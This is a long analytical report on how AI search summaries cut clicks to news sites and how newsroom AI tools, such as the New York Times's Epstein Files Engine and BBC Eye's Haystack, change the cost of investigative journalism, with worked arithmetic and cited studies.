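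Reid's 2025 post remains Google's fullest defence. She writes that total organic clicks were "relatively stable year-over-year" and that Google was sending "slightly more quality clicks" than a year before. She defines a quality click as one after which the user doesn't quickly go back. She accepts that a person who asks for the date of the next full moon may not click, but argues that people who do click after reading an AI response want to learn more. She also says that traffic is moving between sites, and that forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand posts are among those gaining. News sites could therefore lose a lot of traffic even if the total is stable. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* objected that Google had published no data on how many searches lead to a click.

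Researchers have since tested the claim about quality. If AI Overviews mostly removed casual visitors, the remaining visitors should stay longer and return to Google less often. *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* (Southern, 2026) reports that an updated experiment found no measurable difference in either, or in how many visitors left immediately. By these measures, which do not count subscriptions or donations, the lost visits were apparently about as good as the ones that remained.

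On 1 December 2026 Google began showing site owners how many clicks they get from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said these features are "sending billions of clicks to the web every week", according to Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. It also said that among sites whose links appear in them daily, "50% see a higher click-through rate from those features than from Search overall". The click-through rate is clicks divided by the number of times a link appeared.

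Google's figure gives a hobbyist's site the same weight as a national newspaper's, and the other half of the sites see a rate that is no higher. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports a check of ten sites in which the combined rate from AI features was less than half the rate from web search. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, Wilson-Beales (2026) looked at several publishers' figures and also found that AI features usually had the lower rate. Every site's links appeared in AI features more often than before, but the click-through rate fell for most sites. Wilson-Beales warns that these sites are not a fair sample of the web.

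Wilson-Beales also compared articles by age on two sites, and recent ones had a higher click-through rate in AI features than older ones. This looks encouraging for original reporting, but recent articles also do better in ordinary search, and a recent article may still be a rewrite of someone else's story.

A site can also have a high click-through rate from AI features and still lose readers. In an invented example, a newspaper's link appears in 1,000 searches and gets 50 clicks, a rate of 5 per cent. Google then adds AI Overviews to 600 of those searches. In 300 of them, the summary links to the newspaper and brings it 15 clicks, still 5 per cent. In the other 300, the summary links only to rivals, and the newspaper's ordinary link further down gets 6 clicks. The 400 searches without a summary bring 20 clicks, as before. The newspaper now gets 41 clicks instead of 50, a fall of 18 per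 cent. But because its overall rate is now 4.1 per cent, it counts as a site that does better in AI features than in Search overall. A publisher therefore cannot use Google's comparison to work out whether AI has reduced its readership. Wilson-Beales likewise notes that the new reports can't show how much traffic AI has displaced.

### Higher relative value may not pay for the work

The scarcity argument is strongest as a claim that investigations gain value relative to weather and listings. But newsrooms pay reporters out of income, which has often come from popular content. Suppose a newspaper makes a profit of $800,000 a year from sport, recipes and weather. Its investigative team costs $500,000 and brings in $200,000, so the popular pages cover the remaining $300,000. If AI answers reduce the profit on those pages to $200,000, investigations go from bringing in a quarter as much as the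 popular pages to bringing in the same amount. But they still bring in only $200,000, so the newspaper is $100,000 short and would have to increase its income from investigations by half to keep the team.

Scarcity raises the price of original reporting only if publishers can withhold it from people who don't pay. A paywall restricts access to the article, but others can still repeat the facts in it, and AI makes that faster and cheaper. A chatbot that can read the article, or a rival's account of it, can give anyone the main finding within minutes of publication.

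Some journalism is harder for an AI summary to replace, such as a database in which readers can look up their own towing company, or a film of an interview. Reporters who break a story also have an advantage with the next instalment, because people with more to tell tend to contact them first. A reputation for accuracy may be the most valuable of these assets, especially if readers worry about AI-made fakes. An outlet can charge for these things more easily than for a single fact, and outlets that already have a following benefit most.

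### Members, donors and subscribers

Outlets that depend on such a following have some protection from the loss of search traffic. A monthly donor to Mother Jones pays the same whether or not she visits the site, and a newsletter reaches her without going through Google. Donors also pay to make the reporting possible, not only to read it, so a free summary is less of a substitute for what they pay for. Subscribers do pay for access, but many go straight to a newspaper's app or home page.

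American newspapers' income from readers held up far better than their advertising income. According to Pew, circulation brought in $10.7 billion in 2005 and $11.6 billion in 2022, a fall of more than a quarter after inflation.

The protection weakens with time because outlets have to replace supporters who leave, and many new supporters arrive through search. An outlet with 10,000 members might lose a fifth of its members each year and recruit 2,000 new ones, half of whom first arrived from a search engine. If search visits fall by 40 per cent and recruits from search fall at the same rate, the outlet gains 1,600 members a year instead of 2,000. After one year it has 9,600 members, a small enough loss that managers might attribute it to a slow news year. After five years it has about 8,650. Membership eventually settles at 8,000, which reduces the income from members by a fifth even though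 no existing member left because of AI.

EMARKETER's *Google’s 5 AI search updates aim to curb zero-click losses* reports that Google has started to label search results from publications a user subscribes to. The labels may help a publisher keep its existing readers, but people who have never subscribed to that publication won't see them on its results.

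## The view that AI makes investigations cheaper, and what newsroom use shows

An outlet that cannot earn more from its investigations could still continue them if they cost less (a lower c in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model). Optimists about AI think it will lower the cost, because software that reads documents lets two or three reporters do work that once required a large newsroom. In *Divining data*, Jordaan (2025) quotes Zach Seward, who runs The New York Times's AI team, as saying that searching data in new ways gives journalists "a whole new superpower". According to GIJN's *Chaos and Credibility*, the tools can be especially useful to small independent and nonprofit outlets, which have less money and fewer staff than bigger ones.

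### What the tools do

The most common use is searching leaked or released files. A keyword search finds only the words a reporter types. Semantic search turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings, and then finds the passages whose lists are closest to that of the reporter's question. In Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*, Seward says this helped with transcripts from what the article calls an election interference group, because its members never said outright that they would spread misinformation, and a search for that word would have missed the relevant conversations.

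Scanned documents first need optical character recognition (OCR), which turns the picture of a page into text. A language model can then copy the name, date or price from each page into a spreadsheet. Nguyen (2025), in *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit*, describes an internal program called Cheatsheet that works this way. A reporter uploads material such as police records and picks a "recipe", such as translation or classification. The program applies it to every row and puts the results in a new column, with a label warning that AI wrote them. Reporters can chain recipes together to do work that used to take technical skill and days of coding. With Connecticut's towing forms, one recipe might have extracted each car's model and declared value, and another might have looked up what such a car was worth.

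Cheatsheet also accepts video of city council meetings, which few local papers can still afford to attend. A rough transcript is enough to find the minute when a council discussed a contract, but a reporter who wants to quote a councillor has to listen to the recording.

Newsrooms use object-detection models to search satellite images. The Times looked for craters in southern Gaza that matched 2,000-pound bombs, and the Ukrainian outlet Texty looked for the pitted ground left by illegal amber mining, according to CNTI. But newsrooms usually don't own the images. During the US-Israeli war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs restricted its images at the US government's request, and reporters lost much of their ability to check strikes independently.

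Language models also write code. Stanford HAI's *A Trustworthy AI Assistant for Investigative Journalists* describes DataTalk, a free tool that answers questions about US campaign donations and shows the code behind each answer so that others can check the method. The Baltimore Banner has used it to look for stories in the city's log of non-emergency calls. Other systems monitor new records as they appear. The Associated Press (AP) built one that searches federal agencies' data for rules that will affect particular towns.

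Newsrooms were using machine learning in investigations before ChatGPT. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution collected more than 100,000 disciplinary records of doctors and used machine learning to pick out 6,000 likely cases of sexual abuse, which reporters then read. But the newspaper needed a custom model for that one story, and an older GIJN article reported only "a dozen or so success stories" of this kind. A general language model can do a similar job from written instructions, which is the main reason to expect that small teams can now afford this work.

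### Three million pages about Jeffrey Epstein

On 30 January 2026 the US Justice Department released about three million pages, about 200,000 images and more than 1,000 audio and video clips on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. Columbia Journalism Review's *In DOJ’s Botched Epstein Release, Confusion May Be the Goal* describes pages that were out of sequence, in folders with names such as "Data Set 6". The Root's *What NYT Journalists Are Finding in The Epstein Files* reports that two weeks after the release, about 24 New York Times journalists had reviewed roughly 3 per cent of the material. At that pace they would have needed more than a year to review all of it.

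Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, describe in unusual detail the tool that the Times built for the job. A reporter typed a question, such as what the files contained about a certain person. A language model turned the question into database queries on the Epstein documents, the Times's archive, and other outlets' headlines about Epstein. The tool then generated a report that cited the original pages and included a section on what journalists had already published.

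A prototype was running two days after the release, and reporters could use the Engine from 9 February. They were told to distrust its statistics, treat its reports as fallible, check every finding against the documents and add their own reporting. By mid-June more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions. About 60 of the resulting reports concerned named people or similar targets, and at least 20 of those contributed to published articles, including one on the departure of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer. Most leads failed the paper's checks. Many of those that failed concerned living people and unproven allegations, where a mistake could have ruined a reputation and brought a lawsuit.

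The Engine also had to recognise pages that the government had released more than once, because reporters wanted to know what was new. A method called Diff compared the wording and the appearance of two pages and combined the results:

similarity = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) ÷ 3

The added 1 stops blank pages from breaking the calculation. Diff flagged a page as a duplicate if it scored at least 0.92 against its closest match, so a pair with a text similarity of 0.95 and a visual similarity of 0.81 would just qualify. Nguyen and colleagues later compared Diff's decisions with one person's labels on a sample of 400 pairs. They estimate that Diff caught 86 per cent of the duplicates, but that only 28 per cent of the pages it flagged were duplicates.

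At the second rate, roughly 450,000 of the about 630,000 pages that Diff flagged were not true duplicates. Some were the same form filled out on another date, but others were the same page with different passages blacked out, and comparing those can reveal a hidden name. An example query in the paper leaves flagged pages out of the search for new material. If the Engine usually did this, reporters may have missed some of the pages they most wanted to see. Checking the Engine's findings against the original documents would not have revealed the gap, because that check covers only documents the search returned.

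The Times also didn't compare these results with those of reporters working without the Engine, so nobody knows how many of the 20 or more articles its reporters would have produced anyway. An editor told the Reuters Institute that, before the release, they had drawn up a list of about 30 names to look for. A significant BBC story came from a listener who searched the files herself for initials, shortened names and places. She found an email in which Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor, the former Prince Andrew, appeared to share confidential documents with Epstein while serving as a British trade envoy. Police arrested him in February on suspicion of misconduct in public office.

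Smaller operations could search the files too. The Miami Herald, whose reporter Julie K. Brown broke the Epstein story in 2018, used Google's Pinpoint and a commercial program for lawyers. Before the January release, one Reddit user had already used AI to make more than 8,100 files from a congressional committee searchable, according to 404 Media's *Data Hoarder Uses AI to Create Searchable Database of Epstein Files*. Basic search of a huge release therefore no longer requires a rich newsroom. But the Herald's data reporter told the Reuters Institute that its competitors had more reporters and resources.

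### Russian vigilantes and Chinese surveillance

BBC Eye, the BBC's international investigations team, used AI to study nationalist groups in Russia, where reporting on the ground is difficult. Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* is BBC Eye's own account. The team's system, Haystack, collected 10,000 social media posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments, such as whether a post described a raid on migrants. If a person needed two minutes to read and label each post, the job would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks.

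The journalists had to correct the system repeatedly. At first they let it answer "probably" or "probably not", but they got more precise leads when they allowed only "yes", "no" and "not sure". They considered letting the software collect, assess and analyse posts from a single instruction, but found that it was less likely to guess or stray from the task if a reporter directed each stage. The team also reviewed the evidence for the leads by hand. With Haystack's help, they found that a group called Russkaya Obshina appeared to be the most active on the streets, where it carried out patrols and raided workplaces, shops and hostels.

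The BBC has not published an error rate for the 55,000 assessments, so the accuracy of any count based on them is hard to judge. Haystack did only part of the work. Financial documents provided the evidence that people close to the Kremlin ran charities that funded the group, and reporters interviewed more than a dozen people, including current and former members.

A third investigation, by the Associated Press, began with leaks. *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* lists more than 20,000 internal emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, and thousands of pages of classified Chinese government papers, blueprints and accounts that a whistleblower took out of the country. The AP used a language model to search the documents. It found that American technology companies had helped lay the foundations of mass surveillance in China, and that some had pitched their products as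 tools for police to control citizens. IBM and other companies that responded said they had complied with all laws and export controls.

The series took three years and won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting (Peltz, 2026). AI may have saved the AP months of reading, but the project depended on people who risked retribution to hand over the files.

A record eight of the year's Pulitzer winners and finalists disclosed using AI, according to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI use*. The Minnesota Star Tribune used ChatGPT to translate a killer's diary written in imitation Cyrillic, and language experts checked the translation. The Times used GPT-5 to check how its reporters had classified financial regulators' cryptocurrency cases. This check made the work more accurate but did not save the reporters time, because they had already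 classified the cases themselves.

A large collection can also make AI seem to save more labour than it does. *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, describes its investigation of sexualised images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The Times ran two image-recognition models on 525,000 pictures and found that at least 41 per cent of posts probably contained sexualised images of women. People could have estimated that percentage to within about two points from a random sample of 2,400 posts. AI saves far more labour when reporters need to find the few documents that matter in a large collection.

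### What the agents of late 2026 add

With Cheatsheet in 2025, a reporter chose an operation and the program repeated it on every row. An agent selects the operations itself. Given a question, it can choose which collections to search, run several queries, compare the results with earlier coverage and write up its findings with citations. The Times extended this approach to confidential records from Cornell University and to 155,000 pages about UFOs from seven countries.

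In late July the Times combined its agents into a single program called News Agent. Reporters can use it to search the paper's 175-year archive, analyse document collections and draft public records requests, and they can build their own agents (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool*, the source for this account, is a trade article that AI drafted and a journalist edited. It cites no independent measure of the tool's accuracy, and the published usage figures come from the Times's own staff.

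Freelance and specialist reporters get similar help without an engineering department. Craig Silverman, who investigates online deception, used Anthropic's Claude as a research assistant while investigating fake recruiters in a North Korean hiring scam, and discussed his method in Bellingcat's *Using AI In Investigations*. In *From prompts to loops*, the data journalist Jacopo Ottaviani writes that he now uses AI at every stage of a project and feels more like a conductor than a builder. Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes five outlets, in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, that go further and use agents to research, write and check facts.

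Agents have had less success in getting people to talk. When the trade publication The Media Copilot advertised for a freelance writer, at least five AI agents applied. They wrote better than its founder might have expected, but sources ignored the ones that tried to report (Pachal, 2026, *The bots can write. Nobody will talk*). The Connecticut towing investigation began with a tip, which an agent would not have got if nobody would speak to it.

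### How much cheaper an investigation becomes

Suppose an investigation costs $100,000, of which reading documents takes 30 per cent. If AI cuts the cost of reading by 90 per cent, the newsroom saves $27,000, or 27 per cent of the total. Even if reading became free, the newsroom would save only 30 per cent unless AI also cut other costs.

The saving shrinks if reporters have to do more checking. A ProPublica journalist who is enthusiastic about using AI to find leads wrote that it still needs "a lot of human supervision and vetting", in ProPublica's newsletter. Suppose verification originally took $20,000 of the $100,000, and interviews, travel, writing and legal review took the other $50,000. The saving as a share of the original budget is then

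0.30 × 0.90 − 0.20 × g

where g is the growth in verification costs (0.5 means they rise by half).

| Verification cost | Reading | Verification | Everything else | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $3,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $73,000 | −27% |
| Rises by half | $3,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 | $83,000 | −17% |
| Doubles | $3,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $93,000 | −7% |
| Rises by 135% | $3,000 | $47,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | 0% |
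| Triples | $3,000 | $60,000 | $50,000 | $113,000 | +13% |

The amount of verification could plausibly double, because a program that reads everything will produce many more leads than a reporter would. The extra checking is wasted only if none of those leads produces a story. If it confirms a second story that needs another $50,000 of interviews and writing, the newsroom gets two investigations for $143,000, or $71,500 each. At the Times, about one in three of the targeted reports contributed to an article, which suggests that some of the checking was productive, though much of it was not.

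These shares are all invented, and the real ones vary widely. Reading Connecticut's 4,200 towing forms at five minutes each would take 350 hours, and AI might have saved most of that time, though less on the handwritten forms. But the reporters spent much longer waiting for the state to release records. Reading must have been a far larger share of the AP's work on the Landasoft emails.

A newsroom could also investigate more on the same budget, or take on work it would not otherwise have tried. BBC Eye could not have spared people to label 10,000 posts, so Haystack probably increased the team's spending. The benefit of this extra work would not show up in cost figures, and it may well be larger than the savings.

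### Where the savings run out

CNTI's June 2026 briefing is more cautious than most accounts by newsrooms. Its main point is that investigations depend on facts that someone has hidden, and reporters must "request, negotiate, scrape, or purchase" data before any software can analyse it. AI cannot find a payment that nobody recorded or a conversation that nobody wrote down. Existing records are often incomplete or inconsistent, and the problems differ from one investigation to the next. Journalists tracing procurement corruption in East Africa used software to match company names across government records and leaked files, but still had to verify the matches by hand.

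Software built for one story may therefore be of little use for the next, which limits economies of scale. The Times has been able to reuse its document tools, at least for text, but it has a permanent AI team to adapt them. La Silla Vacía, an independent Colombian site, spent 12 months building a single tool for its archive, according to GIJN's *What We Learned Building a Chatbot for La Silla Vacía’s Newsroom Archive*. The Times, the BBC and the AP are large organisations, so their successes show that AI can help with ambitious investigations but are much weaker evidence that a staff of five could have done the same.

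Some individual examples support the other side. For the fact-checking project Arabi Facts Hub, Ibrahim Helal used AI to study thousands of posts that followed the death of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah. He traced a campaign of fake accounts to Saudi Arabia and Iran by looking at the posts' timing, repetition and style. This kind of project suits a small team because the evidence is public and already digital.

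Uploading a leaked file to an AI company's servers can put a confidential source at risk, because the file might identify the source to the company or to anyone who can compel it to hand over data. Newsrooms can reduce this risk by using programs that run on their own computers, such as Datashare, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists offers for free. Small language models can also run locally, but they are usually weaker than the best commercial models, which reporters on the most sensitive stories may have to do without.

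CNTI also reports that AI works less well outside English, especially in languages with little training data. In a study of 34 investigative journalists in five East African countries, some described newsrooms that valued good English above investigative skill, and AI could increase the advantage of journalists with good English. BBC Eye had more success with Russian. Haystack helped team members who did not speak the language find euphemisms for migrants, such as "visiting specialist", which Russian experts then confirmed. But there is a vast amount of Russian text online, so the BBC's success is weak evidence that AI would work as well in Kinyarwanda or Amharic.

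The briefing also describes a "cost disease", which could offset some of the savings. If AI makes public relations staff much more productive, their employers can pay more, and newsrooms must match the pay or lose reporters. If salaries make up 90 per cent of the cost of the investigation that AI has cut from $100,000 to $73,000, a one-fifth rise in salaries would bring the cost back up to about $86,000 and wipe out nearly half the saving. CNTI cites no figure for how far pay has risen for this reason.

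Many of the 44 studies behind the briefing predate the AI agents of 2026, so some of its technical criticisms may already be out of date. But better software won't make officials release records or persuade frightened witnesses to talk.

### Officials and companies have the same tools

Governments and companies can use AI too, and often have more money for it. This Week in Worcester, a local news site in Massachusetts, reported that dozens of Justice Department lawyers were checking AI-made redactions for errors. If such tools improve, agencies could black out documents faster and leave fewer mistakes for reporters to exploit. East African journalists told researchers that they use AI to conceal their identities while their governments expand AI surveillance.

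Official use of AI also gives reporters more to investigate. A US government cost-cutting team used an AI tool to flag more than 2,000 Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. According to GIJN, ProPublica's reporters obtained the code and found that the tool had sometimes grossly inflated a contract's value or flagged one directly tied to patient care. The reporters' advantage in this case came from having the code, which the department had not published.

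AI probably helps reporters most against officials who release so much material that nobody can read it all. A disorderly release of three million pages used to protect someone named deep inside it almost as well as secrecy would. It protects them much less now that a reporter can search every page in minutes, although officials can respond by releasing less.

AI may affect both sides of a public records request, the reporter's and the agency's. Microsoft's *USA TODAY brings AI into real newsroom workflows* (2026), a vendor's account, describes how the newspaper uses AI for its requests, and the Times's News Agent also drafts them. A well-drafted request names the right records and gives an agency less room to refuse. But if anyone can write one in seconds, agencies may receive far more of them. Suppose an agency can answer 100 requests a month and normally receives 100. If AI raises the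 number to 110, the backlog grows by 10 a month, and after a year a reporter who saved an hour on drafting would wait about five weeks longer for the documents. The agency could keep up if it used AI to find and redact records faster and raised its output by 10 per cent.

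## How many readers and how much revenue AI search takes from news sites

The money a newsroom saves on document work won't sustain an investigative team if the newsroom loses more to AI search. Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured part of this loss in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, using a randomised experiment. They paid people to install a browser extension that could hide AI Overviews.

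### What happened when the Overviews disappeared

The 1,065 participants were Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a desktop computer. They kept the extension for up to two weeks in January and February 2026, and it randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups. For 396 people, it changed nothing. For 374, it removed any Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. In a closing survey, over 95 per cent of people in the first two groups said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

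The first two groups made 70,132 searches, and about 42 per cent of these triggered an Overview, counting those the extension removed. On those searches, people who saw the Overview made 0.38 organic clicks on average, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The Overview therefore cut clicks by 38 per cent (0.23 ÷ 0.61). It also raised the share of zero-click searches from 54 to 72 per cent. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66), so it is unlikely that one group was just more inclined to click. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), an updated analysis, put the loss at 39.8 per cent and found no difference in the quality of the remaining visits.

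Sites that used to rank first lost the most. More than 80 per cent of the Overviews appeared above all the ordinary results, and in those cases clicks on the first result fell from 0.23 per search to 0.12. An Overview further down the page made no difference to clicks, but Google chooses the position, and people may behave differently on those searches. Links inside the Overviews did little to make up for the loss. They produced about 8 per cent of all clicks, Agarwal and Sen write in ProMarket.

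Clicks on Google's paid links did not change measurably, although the experiment was too small to detect a modest fall. Participants with and without Overviews both gave Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. These ratings count against the argument that Overviews compensate for lost visits by making search much better, but a general rating after two weeks could easily fail to reflect a saving of ten seconds on each search.

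People in the AI Mode group clicked even less. They made 0.36 clicks per session, compared with 0.52 per search on ordinary Google, and 70 per cent of their sessions ended without a click. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed rated the experience about 3 out of 5. The people who stayed were probably those most comfortable with AI, so the average person might click more than they did. But one session could contain several questions, so the rate per question could be lower than 0.36.

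The experiment did not cover phones, which account for at least 60 per cent of page views in every region that the analytics company Chartbeat measures, according to PPC Land (2026). The participants came from a paid survey panel, and the Overviews reduced clicks more among people over 37 and people comfortable with AI tools. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to all websites and did not report news sites separately. They included only people whose main search engine was Google, so the results do not cover readers who had already switched to a chatbot.

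### Why other studies give different numbers

Other studies of AI answers have found effects ranging from a loss of nearly half the clicks to a small gain in reading. Most of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things.

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, followed the browsing of 900 American adults for the Pew Research Center in March 2025. People clicked on a search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one, a relative difference of 47 per cent. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview in only 1 per cent of visits. Pew recruited its panel by postal address, so it represents the public better than Agarwal and Sen's does. But Pew compared different searches. Google shows Overviews more often for long queries and questions, and someone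 who wants a single fact might not click on a result even without an Overview. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the form of the query and each person's habits, but they don't claim that Overviews caused it.

Among Agarwal and Sen's participants who saw Google's normal results, 28 per cent of searches with an Overview led to a click, compared with 50 per cent of searches without one. The first figure is 44 per cent lower, a gap close to Pew's. When the extension hid the Overview, the 28 per cent rose to 46 per cent, so the Overview itself reduced the share of searches with a click by 39 per cent. Overviews therefore probably caused most of the gap that Pew found.

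Pew's click rates are much lower than the experiment's in both cases, perhaps partly because of how Pew counted clicks. It collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches. Pew would not have recognised as clicks on results any clicks on links that Google no longer showed by then.

The smallest loss was in visits to Wikipedia. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits from search engines to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, from December 2023 to December 2024. This was a natural experiment because Google made Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025.

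| | Monthly search visits per article before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 84.3% |
| German | 624 | 557 | 89.2% |

The English and German editions both lost visitors, but the English one lost more. English articles received about 5.5 per cent fewer search visits than if they had followed the German trend (84.3 / 89.2 = 0.945). Compared with the French trend, the shortfall was 4.8 per cent.

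These figures are averages that include many readers who never saw an Overview. About 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If Overviews affected nobody else, a 5 per cent loss overall would mean a loss of about 13 per cent among American readers. The American figure is probably lower, because Overviews reached other countries during 2024. Google also showed them for fewer searches then than it does now. The Wikipedia result is therefore compatible with a 38 per cent loss on searches that bring up an Overview.

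It is also less certain than the two similar estimates make it look. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a loss of 16.5 per cent, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat only as support for the direction of the effect. They can rule out no loss only if other causes made the English and German trends diverge by no more than about 40 per cent of the largest divergence before May 2024. Google disputes using referrals as a measure, according to Southern's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (2026).

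The Washington Post saw a small gain in reading when it put AI answers on its own site. In a trial in October and November 2024, some readers who searched its archive saw an AI answer, with links to up to five articles, above the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the trial, which involved 37,561 readers. Those who got the answers read 18 per cent less per search, counting only articles they opened. But they searched 29 per cent more often, so reading per person rose by about 6 per cent (1.29 × 0.82 ≈ 1.06).

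That result doesn't carry over to Google. Another search on the Post's site returns only links to Post articles, whereas another Google search returns links to many different sites, and the person may read another Overview and stop. Larger losses are also harder to make up. Readers have to search 22 per cent more often to offset an 18 per cent fall per search, but 61 per cent more often to offset a 38 per cent fall. Agarwal and Sen's participants made about 98 searches each with Overviews and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

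### How often a news search brings up an Overview

An Overview can take clicks from an investigation only if it appears when people search for the story. For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent thousands of queries to Google in December 2025. Google returned an Overview for 51.5 per cent of a sample of real users' queries, but for only 8.1 per cent of queries on trending topics. For topics that had started trending within the past five days, the figure was 4.8 per cent.

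Google may be limiting its summaries because they are unreliable while events are unfolding. One Overview named the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place, and the only cited source that supported it was a satirical sports account. The trending topics came from Google's list, which mixes sport and entertainment with politics, so the rate for serious news could differ somewhat.

By contrast, Google answered 93.8 per cent of questions about politicians with an AI Overview. Grossman and colleagues had asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for.

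A newspaper that exposes a senator's finances may therefore lose few search clicks to Overviews in the first few days, when people search for the story itself. A year later, a voter who looks up the senator will probably get an Overview, which may include the newspaper's finding. The newspaper then loses a reader who might have subscribed. These figures are a year old, and Google could start summarising breaking news once it trusts the software enough.

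### From lost clicks to lost visits

If Overviews appear on 42 per cent of searches and reduce clicks on those searches by 38 per cent, they remove about 16 per cent of all search clicks (0.42 × 0.38). This assumes that searches with and without Overviews would otherwise produce the same number of clicks, which is nearly true in the experiment (0.61 and 0.66 per search). The experiment's overall results are similar. Across all searches, clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, or 19 per cent. Over two weeks, participants who saw Overviews made about 15 per cent fewer clicks than those who didn't (about 51 each, compared with 60). The count per person also accounts for any change in how often people search.

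A news site's total visits fall by less, because many readers arrive in other ways:

loss of all visits = share of visits from search × share of searches with an Overview × 0.38

For a site that gets 30 per cent of its visits from search, the loss is 0.30 × 0.42 × 0.38, or about 5 per cent. The table gives the loss for other cases. The 19 per cent column uses Chartbeat's figure for news sites in July 2025, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat*. That figure includes Google Discover, a feed that suggests articles without a search, so the share from search alone is lower.

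| Share of searches with an Overview | 19% of visits from search | 30% from search | 60% from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% (trending topics) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 42% (experiment's average) | 3.0% | 4.8% | 9.6% |
| 93.8% (questions about politicians) | 6.8% | 10.7% | 21.4% |

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that publishers earn roughly $9 to $31 from display advertising per thousand page views. If a newspaper lost 16 per cent of a million monthly search visits, and each visitor would have viewed one page, it would lose about $1,400 to $4,900 a month in advertising, or $17,000 to $59,000 a year. For comparison, the Post and Courier's first "Uncovered" story cost $38,000. The newspaper would also lose whatever those visitors might have paid in subscriptions or donations.

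### The losses that publishers report

Publishers have reported larger losses than this, and the losses have grown. Digital Content Next, an American trade body, collected figures from 19 of its roughly 40 member companies in May and June 2025. The median fall in visits from Google search was 10 per cent from a year earlier, according to Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* (2025). News companies lost 7 per cent and other companies 14 per cent, which fits with Google showing few Overviews for breaking news. The 25 per cent in the headline is the top of the range for most members' losses.

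A British trade body found that Google search traffic to eight large publishing groups fell 7.1 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2025. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, forecasts that this traffic will halve by the third quarter of 2027, assuming it keeps falling at that pace. One quarterly change is a weak basis for such a forecast, since it may partly reflect the season or the news.

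The decline did get steeper, though. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell by 34 per cent between December 2024 and December 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), another AI-drafted trade article, gives the most recent Chartbeat figure, a fall of 40 per cent from July 2025 to July 2026, twice as steep as the year before. If the earlier fall was about 20 per cent, Google's referrals to these publishers have roughly halved in two years (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). The American publisher Ziff Davis lost about 37 per cent of its organic Google referrals (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

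Search traffic has fallen most at small sites. Chartbeat found drops of 60 per cent at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47 per cent at medium-sized sites and 22 per cent at sites with more than 100,000. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* says the drops happened over two years, but Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) labels the same numbers "YoY" (year on year), so it is unclear how fast traffic is falling. Many local and nonprofit newsrooms are probably in the two smaller groups, and fewer readers know them well enough to go straight to their home pages.

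Yet total page views across Chartbeat's network fell by only 6 per cent, from 7.64 billion a week in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. The two findings are compatible because large sites dominate the total and get only a minority of their readers from search. If search supplies 19 per cent of traffic, a one-third fall in search traffic alone lowers the total by about 6 per cent. Some of the decline may be unrelated to search, because 2024 had elections in the United States, India, Britain and several other large countries.

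Chartbeat describes the change as a redistribution because clicks from one page of a site to another rose from about 38 to 41 per cent of page views. That share rose mainly because total page views fell. The number of these clicks barely increased, from roughly 2.90 billion to 2.95 billion a week. Email, private messages and apps also account for a larger share than before. Chatbots still bring less than 1 per cent of page views, which replaces only a small fraction of the readers that news sites have lost from search.

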